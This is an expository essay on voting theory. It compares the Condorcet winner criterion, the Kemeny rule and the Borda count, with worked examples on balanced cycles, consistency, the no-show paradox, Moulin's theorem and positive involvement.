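The total A + D is the same for every ranking, because it is the number of voters times the number of pairs. Turning a disagreement into an agreement multiplies the probability by p/(1 − p), which is greater than 1. So the most likely ranking is the one with the most agreements, whatever the exact value of p. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that this is the Kemeny ranking.

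Suppose that 13 voters prefer a to b by 8 to 5, b to c by 11 to 2, and c to a by 7 to 6. (These are the counts if six voters have the ranking abc, five have bca and two have cab.) The majorities form a cycle. The ranking abc agrees with 8 + 11 + 6 = 25 of the 39 pairwise votes, and the others do worse:

| Ranking | Agreements |
|---|---|
| abc | 25 |
| bca | 23 |
| bac | 22 |
| cab | 17 |
| acb | 16 |
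| cba | 14 |

The most likely ranking is therefore abc, with a on top. But the Borda scores are 14 for a, 16 for b and 9 for c, so the Borda count elects b.

### The best ranking and the best alternative

The top of the most likely ranking is not always the alternative most likely to be best. To find the latter, we have to add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put an alternative first. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote and r = p/(1 − p), the chances that a, b and c are best are in the proportions

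r²⁵ + r¹⁶ for a, r²³ + r²² for b, and r¹⁷ + r¹⁴ for c.

The single most likely ranking has a on top, but the other ranking with a on top is unlikely, while both of those with b on top are fairly likely. So the answer depends on p:

| | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.55 | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| p = 0.60 | 56% | 41% | 3% |

The two are equally likely at p of about 0.558. Below that, Borda's choice is better.

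When p is close to one half, r is close to 1, and r^A is approximately 1 + A(r − 1). The chance that x is best then depends on the total number of agreements over all the rankings with x on top. These rankings all put x above its rivals, and they put every other pair in each order equally often, so the other pairs add the same amount whichever alternative is on top. The total therefore varies only with x's Borda score. The totals here are 41 for a, 45 for b and 31 for c.

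Condorcet was wrong to think that the alternative that wins every majority vote is always the one most likely to be best. Young notes that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate. In Condorcet's profile of 81 voters, a is the Condorcet winner, but by the same calculation b is more likely than a to be best if p is below about 0.515.

But the votes suggest that p is higher than that. The ranking abc agrees with 170 of the 243 pairwise votes in that profile, or 70%. If p is about 0.7, the model strongly favours a. In the 13-voter example the share is 64%, which also points to a, though 13 voters are too few for a reliable estimate.

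The model fits the 81 voters badly. With p = 0.7, we would expect about 57 of them to be right about each pair, so the 41-to-40 split between a and b and the 69-to-12 split between b and c would both be very unlikely. A more realistic model would make close pairs harder to judge, but then the Kemeny ranking is no longer guaranteed to be the most likely one.

### Are the judgements independent?

If voters submit rankings, their judgements of different pairs can't be independent. A voter who judged a against b, b against c, and a against c independently would produce a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 24% when p = 0.6. Keeping only the combinations of judgements that form a ranking gives the Mallows model, with the correct order as its reference ranking and a swap factor of (1 − p)/p. The Kemeny ranking is still the most likely correct order, because the probability that the judgements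 form a ranking is the same whichever order is correct.

The assumption that voters are independent is a more serious problem, because voters share sources of information and can all make the same mistake. If each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right about a given pair, a majority of 101 independent voters is right 98% of the time. If about a third of the voters instead copy each of three commentators, who are independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right only 65% of the time, even though the count would look just as convincing.

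The argument also depends on there being a correct order. This is reasonable to assume for skating judges, but less so for an election in which voters want different things and none of them is mistaken.

The Kemeny rule can also be justified without assuming that a correct order exists. Kemeny presented it as a compromise among the voters' rankings. *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin* (Zwicker, 2004) gives a geometric version, in which each ranking is a point with one coordinate per pair of candidates, equal to 1 for one order and −1 for the other. The Kemeny ranking is the one whose point is closest to the average of the voters' points. But Zwicker points out that the Borda count also has this form, with different points, so the idea of an average isn't a reason to choose one rule over the other.

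### Should balanced cycles cancel?

The best-known modern argument against the Condorcet winner is Saari's. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) reports a recent shift towards the Borda count and cites his work as an example.

Saari's argument starts with groups of voters who seem to balance each other. If one voter has the ranking abc, another bca and a third cab, each alternative is first once, second once and last once. A rule that treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally must produce a three-way tie among them. He concludes that adding such a group to a larger electorate should not change the result, just as a vote for x and a vote for y cancel in a two-way contest.

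We can apply this to Condorcet's 81 voters. First remove ten voters with each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, then one with each of acb, cba and bac:

| Ranking | All voters | After removing the first 30 | After removing three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| acb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cab | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| bac | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| bca | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| cba | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a against b | 41–40 | 21–30 | 20–28 |

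All 48 remaining voters rank c last, and b defeats a by 28 to 20, so b seems the better choice. The Borda count elects b by 8 points both before and after the removals.

The example also proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule can ignore balanced cycles, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Balinski and Laraki. A Condorcet-consistent rule must elect b from the 48 voters and a from all 81, even though the ballots of the other 33 voters form balanced cycles.

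In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, Saari (1999) shows that with three alternatives, cycles of this kind account for every difference between the Borda order and the pairwise majorities. In the 81-voter profile, the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a are 1, 57 and −39, which add up to 19. Subtracting a third of this sum from each margin removes the cyclic part and leaves −5⅓, 50⅔ and −45⅓. The majorities now give the order b, a, c, which is the Borda order. The Borda scores don't change, because each alternative loses 6⅓ against one rival and gains 6⅓ against the other.

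Saari argues that the cyclic part should be ignored because pairwise voting cannot distinguish the voters abc, bca and cab from people with irrational preferences. If we allow cyclic preferences, exactly five combinations of three voters produce the same pairwise counts, and four of them contain at least one voter who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Saari thinks a cycle is a natural result for those four, so in his view a majority cycle reflects the wishes of irrational voters who do not exist.

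This explanation is weaker than the example. Borda scores are sums of pairwise counts, so the Borda count can't distinguish the five combinations either and declares a tie in all of them.

### Risse's reply and Saari's answer

Risse accepts that two voters with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, should cancel out. Removing them takes one vote from each side of every pair, and both the Kemeny rule and the Borda count give the same result without them. But removing abc, bca and cab takes away two votes for a over b and only one for b over a, even though each candidate appears once in each place.

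Which groups of ballots are neutral depends on what the vote is for. Someone who wants to rank alternatives by their average place will let the cycles cancel, and someone who wants the ranking with the most pairwise support will not. Risse concludes that Saari's principle seems neutral only to people who already favour the Borda count. He thinks it is a common mistake to reject a rule for violating a condition that its supporters have no reason to accept.

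Risse also rejects the point about irrational voters. The Borda count requires each voter to submit a ranking, so it could not be used at all if some voters had cyclic preferences. A dispute between the two rules can therefore concern only voters who have a ranking.

Saari's *Which is better: the Condorcet or Borda winner?* (2006) answers this last point. We can compute Borda scores from pairwise counts, so the Borda count does apply to cyclic preferences. A voter who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a gives each candidate one point. Saari is right, but this doesn't explain why someone who cares about pairwise support should let the cycles cancel. He also complains that Risse's word "reasonable" has too little content. Risse welcomes an argument that approval voting can produce the outcomes of almost any rule from sincere ballots, and Saari points out that these outcomes may include the Condorcet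 loser.

We can test the cancellation principle by letting c withdraw. Of the 30 voters in the first group we removed, 20 prefer a to b, so the group is not neutral when only a and b are on the ballot. Saari's principle therefore makes the choice between a and b depend on whether c, the Condorcet loser among the 81 voters, stays in the race.

Borda's supporters can reply that c's position is still informative. Voters who prefer b to a rank c between them much more often than voters who prefer a to b do, so perhaps those who prefer b have stronger preferences.

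Risse thinks that both rules are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other on terms the other must accept. He seems right, at least about cancellation. The 81-voter example shows what the two sides disagree about, but it can't persuade anyone who starts from pairwise comparisons.

### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose 51 voters slightly prefer a to b, while 49 strongly prefer b to a. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 51 would rate a at 6 and b at 5, and the 49 would rate a at 0 and b at 10. Majority rule elects a, although a's average rating is 3.06 and b's is 7.45.

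This is an objection to majority rule, but the Borda count, plurality and instant-runoff voting also elect *a* here. With two options, a ranking contains no information about how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. The objection supports the Borda count in particular only if rankings of more options do contain such information.

The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, saw the number of options a voter places between x and y as a rough measure of how much the voter prefers one to the other. The measure becomes less rough as the number of options grows. On this view, we should expect a new option to affect the result, since it gives us more information.

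However, the measure depends on which candidates are on the ballot. In the example where three voters have the ranking a, b, c and two have b, c, a, suppose that c is a slightly worse copy of b. The two voters put c between b and a only because it is so similar to b. Its position gives no new information about how much they dislike a, but it is enough to make b win. A party could exploit this by nominating extra candidates. Dummett proposed ways to reduce this danger.

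Score voting asks voters directly how strong their preferences are, which seems better if strength matters, but it also lets them exaggerate. In the earlier example with five voters and grades from 0 to 4, candidate a wins with an average of 2.6 to 2.4 for c. The third voter grades a at 2 and c at 3. Changing these grades to 1 and 4 reverses the averages and makes c win. There is also no obvious way to check that one person's 4 means the same as another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that too few grades can prevent a large minority with strong preferences from prevailing, while too many can let a small, vocal minority prevail.

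Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, makes exaggeration expensive. Voters buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v² dollars, so five votes cost $25. The organisers then divide the money among the voters. But $25 is a smaller sacrifice for a rich voter than for a poor one, so the number of votes people buy reflects their wealth as well as the strength of their preferences.

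Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) simulated elections using survey data and several theoretical models, and compared 54 voting rules by the total utility of the winner. Most of the rules had very similar scores. This suggests that cases like the one with 51 and 49 voters are uncommon in practice, or that most rules handle them about equally well, though that doesn't help the 49 voters when such a case does occur.

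### Fishburn's example

Peter Fishburn gave an example that puts the objection in its sharpest form, using only rankings:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, e, a, b, c |
| 2 | e, a, c, b, d |
| 3 | c, d, e, a, b |
| 4 | d, e, b, c, a |
| 5 | e, b, a, d, c |

Candidate d defeats each of the others by three votes to two, so d is the Condorcet winner. But compare the places of d and e:

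| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate e has as many first places as d, more places in the top two, and more in the top three. If we pair their places from best to worst, e's place is at least as high as d's in every pair. So no positional scoring rule puts d ahead of e. The Borda count, for example, gives e 16 points and d 12.

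This supports other scoring rules as well as the Borda count. If each place is worth the same to every voter, and a higher place is always worth more than a lower one, then e gives the voters more in total than d does, whatever the exact values are. People who didn't know which of the five voters they would be would have good reason to choose e.

A defender of the Condorcet winner can reject the assumption that a given place is worth the same to every voter. Voter 2, who ranks d last, may think all five candidates are nearly equally good, while voter 1, who ranks d just above e, may think d is far better than e. The table of places also doesn't show who prefers whom. It matches d's last place with voter 2 against e's third place with voter 3, although voter 3 prefers d to e.

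The defender can also ask what happens if a, b and c withdraw. All five voters rank a and b below e, and four rank c below e. Without these three candidates, d beats e by three votes to two, and no voter has changed their mind about d or e.

Still, the ballots give us some reason to favour e. The three voters who prefer d all rank e immediately below d, while the other two rank e first and d fourth or last. Judging from this evidence alone, e would probably leave the voters better off overall. The case for d is that three of the five voters prefer d to e, and their votes should not count for less because of a guess about how strongly they feel.

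## Conflicts with merging electorates and with turning out to vote

The arguments so far concern a fixed set of voters, but two other objections concern what happens when that set changes. If two districts each elect the same candidate, we would expect them to elect that candidate when combined. We would also expect that nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. With enough candidates and voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee either.

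### Merging two electorates

A rule for choosing winners is consistent across electorates if, whenever two separate groups of voters share at least one winner, the merged group elects exactly the shared winners. For example, if one group elects a and the other declares a tie between a and b, the merged group must elect a alone. Some writers call this condition reinforcement.

Nine voters are enough to produce a clash with the Condorcet winner criterion:

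| Group | Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | a, c, b |
| First | 2 | c, b, a |
| First | 2 | b, a, c |
| Second | 2 | a, b, c |
| Second | 1 | b, a, c |

In the first group, a defeats c, c defeats b and b defeats a, each by four votes to two. The three rankings form a balanced cycle, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie. In the second group, a is the majority favourite, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects a, and consistency then requires the merged group to elect a. But among all nine voters, b defeats both a and c by five votes to four, so b is the Condorcet winner.

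Breaking the tie in the first group doesn't remove the conflict. Whichever alternative the rule elects there loses to another by four votes to two, and we can rename the alternatives in the second group to produce the same conflict.

Young and Levenglick proved a more general result for their stricter version of the criterion, under which a rule must elect exactly the weak Condorcet winners when any exist. Such a rule cannot be consistent if it must also choose a winner in even one profile without a weak Condorcet winner. Suppose that x wins in such a profile of n voters, but y defeats x by a margin of k. Add a second group, in which n + k voters rank x first and y second, and n voters rank y first and x second. The Condorcet winner of this group is x, so consistency requires x to win alone after the merger. But in the merged group, x and y tie and both defeat every other candidate, so the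 rule must elect both.

Peyton Young had already shown in 1975 that a rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike is consistent exactly when it is a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. Scoring rules are consistent because the points from the two groups add up, so an alternative with the highest total in both groups also has the highest total in the merged group. In the nine-voter example, the Borda count gives every alternative 6 points in the first group, and a leads b by 5 to 4 in the second, so a wins the merged election by 11 to 10.

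Instant-runoff voting violates both the Condorcet winner criterion and consistency, so giving up the first is not enough to achieve the second. Suppose that one district has four voters with the ranking a, b, c, two with b, a, c and four with c, b, a. The count eliminates b, and a beats c by 6 to 4. Another district has four voters with the ranking a, b, c, six with b, a, c and three with c, a, b. There the count eliminates c, and a beats b by 7 to 6. When the districts merge, c has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and b beats a by 12 to 11.

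Consistency also requires balanced cycles to cancel, as Saari thinks they should. If a group's ballots produce a tie among all the alternatives, adding them to another group's ballots cannot change that group's result. Anyone who accepts Risse's reply to Saari therefore has a reason to reject consistency.

### Agreeing on a whole ranking

For a rule that returns rankings, consistency requires that if the rule returns at least one common ranking for two groups of voters, it must return exactly their common rankings when the groups merge. The Kemeny rule, which minimises pairwise disagreements with the voters, satisfies this condition for the same reason that scoring rules satisfy the version for winners. The disagreements from the two groups add up, so a ranking with the smallest total in both groups also has the smallest total in the merged group.

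For the nine voters, the Kemeny rule returns acb, cba and bac for the first group, and abc for the second. The groups have no ranking in common, so the rule can return bac for the merged group without violating consistency. Both groups have a ranking in which a wins, but the first group's puts c above b and the second's puts b above c.

Copeland's rule fails consistency in this example. Each alternative has one win in the first group, so the rule allows all six orders, including the second group's order, abc. Consistency would require the rule to return abc for the merged group, but it returns bac.

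Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only ranking rule that treats alternatives alike, is consistent, and satisfies their Condorcet property (the neighbour condition). They didn't need to assume that the rule treats voters alike, because this follows from the other conditions.

The proof first shows that such a rule can depend only on the margins. Suppose that two groups, P and Q, have the same margins, and let R be a third group with exactly the opposite margins. In P and R together, every pair ties. The neighbour condition lets us swap tied neighbours, so the rule must return every possible ranking. The same is true of Q and R together. Adding Q and R to P leaves P's rankings unchanged, and adding P and R to Q leaves Q's unchanged. Both produce the same merged group, so P and Q must have the same rankings.

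The rest of the proof shows that the Kemeny rule is the only suitable way to turn margins into rankings. With three alternatives, every table of margins for which abc is a Kemeny ranking is a combination of five simple tables. The conditions force the Kemeny result for each of the five, and consistency extends it to their combinations. For more alternatives, Young and Levenglick use a geometric argument. They also show that the neighbour condition is necessary. If the Condorcet property applied only to alternatives that tie with all the others, two more rules would qualify: the Kemeny rule with its rankings reversed, and the rule that always returns every ranking.

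This theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility result for winners, because two groups can agree on a winner without agreeing on a whole ranking. The Kemeny rule can even elect a outright in both groups and b after the merger:

| Group | Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | a, c, b |
| First | 3 | c, b, a |
| First | 3 | b, a, c |
| Second | 3 | a, b, c |
| Second | 2 | b, a, c |

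The only Kemeny ranking is acb in the first group and abc in the second. Among all 15 voters, b defeats both a and c by 8 to 7, so the Kemeny ranking is bac. If the vote is to fill one office, a loses despite ranking first in both groups, and the groups' disagreement about the order of b and c does little to justify that. The theorem is a better argument for the Kemeny rule when the voters need a full ranking. Even then, consistency seldom applies if there are many alternatives, since two groups are unlikely to agree on the whole order.

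### The no-show paradox

A single-winner voting rule satisfies participation if voting never gives a voter a worse result than staying home. A violation is called a no-show paradox, a name Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams introduced in 1983 for a flaw in instant-runoff voting. The paradox occurred in Alaska's 2022 special election, where 6,000 of the voters who ranked Peltola last could have made her lose by not voting.

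Positional scoring rules satisfy participation if they break ties in a fixed order. A voter who prefers x to y never gives y more points than x, so casting the ballot can't help y overtake x.

The Kemeny rule can violate participation with only four voters. If three voters have the rankings abcd, cdab and dabc, the only Kemeny ranking is dabc, so d wins. If a fourth voter with the ranking bcda joins them, all four ballots are Kemeny rankings, and each has a different alternative on top. If the tie-breaker picks a, the new voter has changed the winner from their third choice to their last. If it picks another alternative, the voter who ranks that one last would have done better by not voting. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) use such a profile to prove that the Kemeny rule violates participation however ties are broken when there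 are four or more alternatives and at least four voters. For minimax, the corresponding number of voters is seven.

### Moulin's theorem

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that if there are at least four alternatives and 25 voters, no rule that elects a single winner satisfies both participation and the Condorcet winner criterion. Brandt and colleagues lowered the number of voters to 12 and proved that this is the minimum.

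A version of their argument with 17 voters is short enough to give in full. It starts with ten voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |

Swapping a with d and b with c leaves this profile unchanged. We can therefore assume that a or b wins, since the same argument with the names swapped covers the cases where c or d wins.

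1. Two voters with the ranking abcd join. The winner must still be a or b, because otherwise at least one of them would have done better to stay at home.
2. If a is now the winner, let three voters with the ranking acbd join. Their favourite is already winning, so a must still win. But c now defeats every rival by 8 to 7, so c is the Condorcet winner.
3. If b is the winner instead, let five voters with the ranking bacd join. Then b must still win. But a now defeats b and c by 9 to 8 each, and d by 12 to 5, so a is the Condorcet winner.

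Both cases lead to a contradiction. The proof also works for more than four alternatives if every voter ranks the extra ones at the bottom.

To get down to 12 voters, Brandt and colleagues also remove voters who rank the current winner last. Removing these voters can't change the winner, because they would prefer any other winner. For example, if a wins among the 12 voters after the first step, two voters with the ranking bdca can leave and one with the ranking acdb can join. Participation requires that a still win, but c now defeats every rival by 6 to 5.

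They found these proofs with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. For four alternatives and up to 11 voters, the solver found a rule that satisfies both demands. The rule is a look-up table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible tables of margins. It elects a minimax winner in 99.8% of them, but unlike minimax it always chooses from the Smith set. A small committee could use it, although nobody has a simple description of how it works.

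Allowing ties helps only a little. If voters judge a tied result by their favourite among the winners, the conflict begins at 17 voters instead of 12. If they judge it by their least favourite, it begins at 14. Choosing the winner by lottery doesn't help if voting must always give each voter a lottery at least as good as the one they would get by abstaining, for any utilities consistent with their ranking. The conflict then begins at 12 voters again.

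### Why three alternatives are different

With three alternatives, minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies both demands, as Moulin showed. Suppose that a new voter has the ranking x, y, z, and compare each alternative's worst margin before and after this voter joins:

- If x was winning, it still wins. Both of its margins rise by one, and no rival's worst margin can rise by more.
- If y was winning, z cannot overtake it. Both of z's margins fall by one, and y's worst margin can't fall by more.
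- If z was winning, the new voter can't make the result any worse.

Some Condorcet-consistent rules do worse. Mohsin, Han and colleagues give a 14-voter example for Copeland's rule in *Computational Complexity of Verifying the Group No-show Paradox*. Six voters rank the alternatives bac, four rank them acb and four rank them cba. Each alternative wins one pairwise contest, and a wins the tie by alphabetical order. If two of the cba voters stay home, b and c tie, and the extra half point makes b the winner, which both absent voters prefer to a.

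With four alternatives, minimax can fail too. In the ten-voter profile, b and c tie under minimax because each has a worst defeat of 7 to 3, b against a and c against d. Suppose the tie-breaker picks b. If a voter with the ranking abcd joins, b's worst defeat grows to 8 to 3, while c's shrinks to 7 to 4. So c wins, although the new voter prefers b to c.

### Positive involvement

This last result may be reasonable. The new voter prefers b to c, but also strengthens a, the main threat to b, and weakens d, the main threat to c. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) argue from cases of this kind in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* that participation is too strong a requirement when majorities form cycles. They prefer positive involvement, which requires only that adding a voter who ranks a winner first never makes that winner lose. Such a voter doesn't support anyone against the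 winner, so a violation can't be defended in the same way.

Minimax satisfies positive involvement, because a voter who ranks x first raises each of x's margins by one, and no rival's worst margin can rise by more than one. Scoring rules and instant-runoff voting also satisfy it. Copeland's rule, the Kemeny rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all satisfy the extended criterion but violate positive involvement.

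Holliday (2024), in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, shows that when rankings are complete and have no ties, a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies positive involvement can elect x only if each alternative that defeats x has itself suffered a defeat at least as large as x's defeat by it. The seven-voter example in which the Kemeny and Slater rankings differ shows why. In that example, e defeats a by 6 to 1 and e's own defeats are all 4 to 3, yet Copeland's rule and Slater's rule elect a. If two more voters join who rank a first and e second, e defeats a and b by 6 to 3 and each of the others by 5 to 4. This makes e the Condorcet winner, so both rules now elect e, and the two new voters have made a lose by ranking it first.

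A supporter of Copeland's rule could say that e deserves to win among the nine voters, but e already had a strong claim among the seven, since it was two votes away from being the Condorcet winner and a was further away. Holliday and Pacuit make a similar but more general point that a violation may show that a rule's basic method of choosing winners is wrong even in elections where no violation occurs.

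Holliday and Pacuit's method, Split Cycle, satisfies both positive involvement and the Condorcet winner criterion. It ignores the narrowest defeat in each majority cycle, then elects every candidate who is still undefeated. Unlike minimax, it never elects a Condorcet loser, but it can leave ties even when all the margins are different. With four candidates and no equal margins, Split Cycle has more than one winner in 104 of the 1,920 essentially different patterns of defeats and relative margins.

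Holliday's impossibility theorem shows that a Condorcet-consistent rule can't avoid both of these disadvantages and still satisfy positive involvement. In 2024 he proved this only for rules that depend on the order of the margins by size. His 2026 proof removes that restriction with a five-candidate example. The theorem also holds with negative involvement, which requires that adding a voter who ranks a loser last never makes that loser win.

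### How likely the conflicts are

Neither kind of conflict can occur if every electorate involved has a Condorcet winner. If a is the Condorcet winner in two groups, a also defeats every rival in the merged group, because the margins add up. If x is the Condorcet winner before some voters join, and the new voters all prefer x to y, they increase x's margin over y, so y can't become the Condorcet winner.

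In Alaska, for example, Begich was the Condorcet winner with or without the 6,000 voters, so a Condorcet-consistent rule would have elected him either way. Since public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, conflicts under Condorcet-consistent rules should be rare. They are still possible, because a cycle could appear if enough voters stayed home, but when the margins are thousands of votes, that would take a large group.

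Simulations also suggest that the no-show paradox is uncommon when there are few alternatives. In *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory*, Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019) tested six Condorcet-consistent rules under five models of voters' preferences. With four alternatives, fewer than 4% of profiles contained a voter who could gain by not voting, except under Copeland's rule. The paradox became much more likely as the number of alternatives grew.

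Mohsin and colleagues found few cases in recorded elections from PrefLib where a group of voters could have gained by all abstaining. Checking whether such a group exists is NP-hard for minimax, Copeland's rule, Black's rule and instant-runoff voting, so voters would often struggle to exploit the paradox even if they knew everyone's ballots.

Holliday and Pacuit warn that low frequencies of violations can be misleading, because a single voter rarely changes the result in a large electorate. They therefore compare how often voters make their own favourite lose with how often voters make any candidate lose. By this measure, some rules do surprisingly badly, including Copeland's rule and Nanson's rule when there are many candidates. Holliday and Pacuit also recommend looking at the profiles where two rules disagree, since only these matter when choosing between the rules. Violations are much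 more common in these profiles.

Participation is a more compelling demand than consistency for winners. Real voters have to decide whether to vote, and a rule can harm them by giving a worse result when they do. Few elections involve merging two groups that have already chosen winners. Consistency is also much more restrictive, since it rules out every symmetric method except scoring rules, and a win in a cycle may be too narrow to be good evidence of what a larger group should choose. But if the main worry is that people will hurt their favourite candidate by voting, positive involvement is enough to prevent that, and a rule can satisfy it and still elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.
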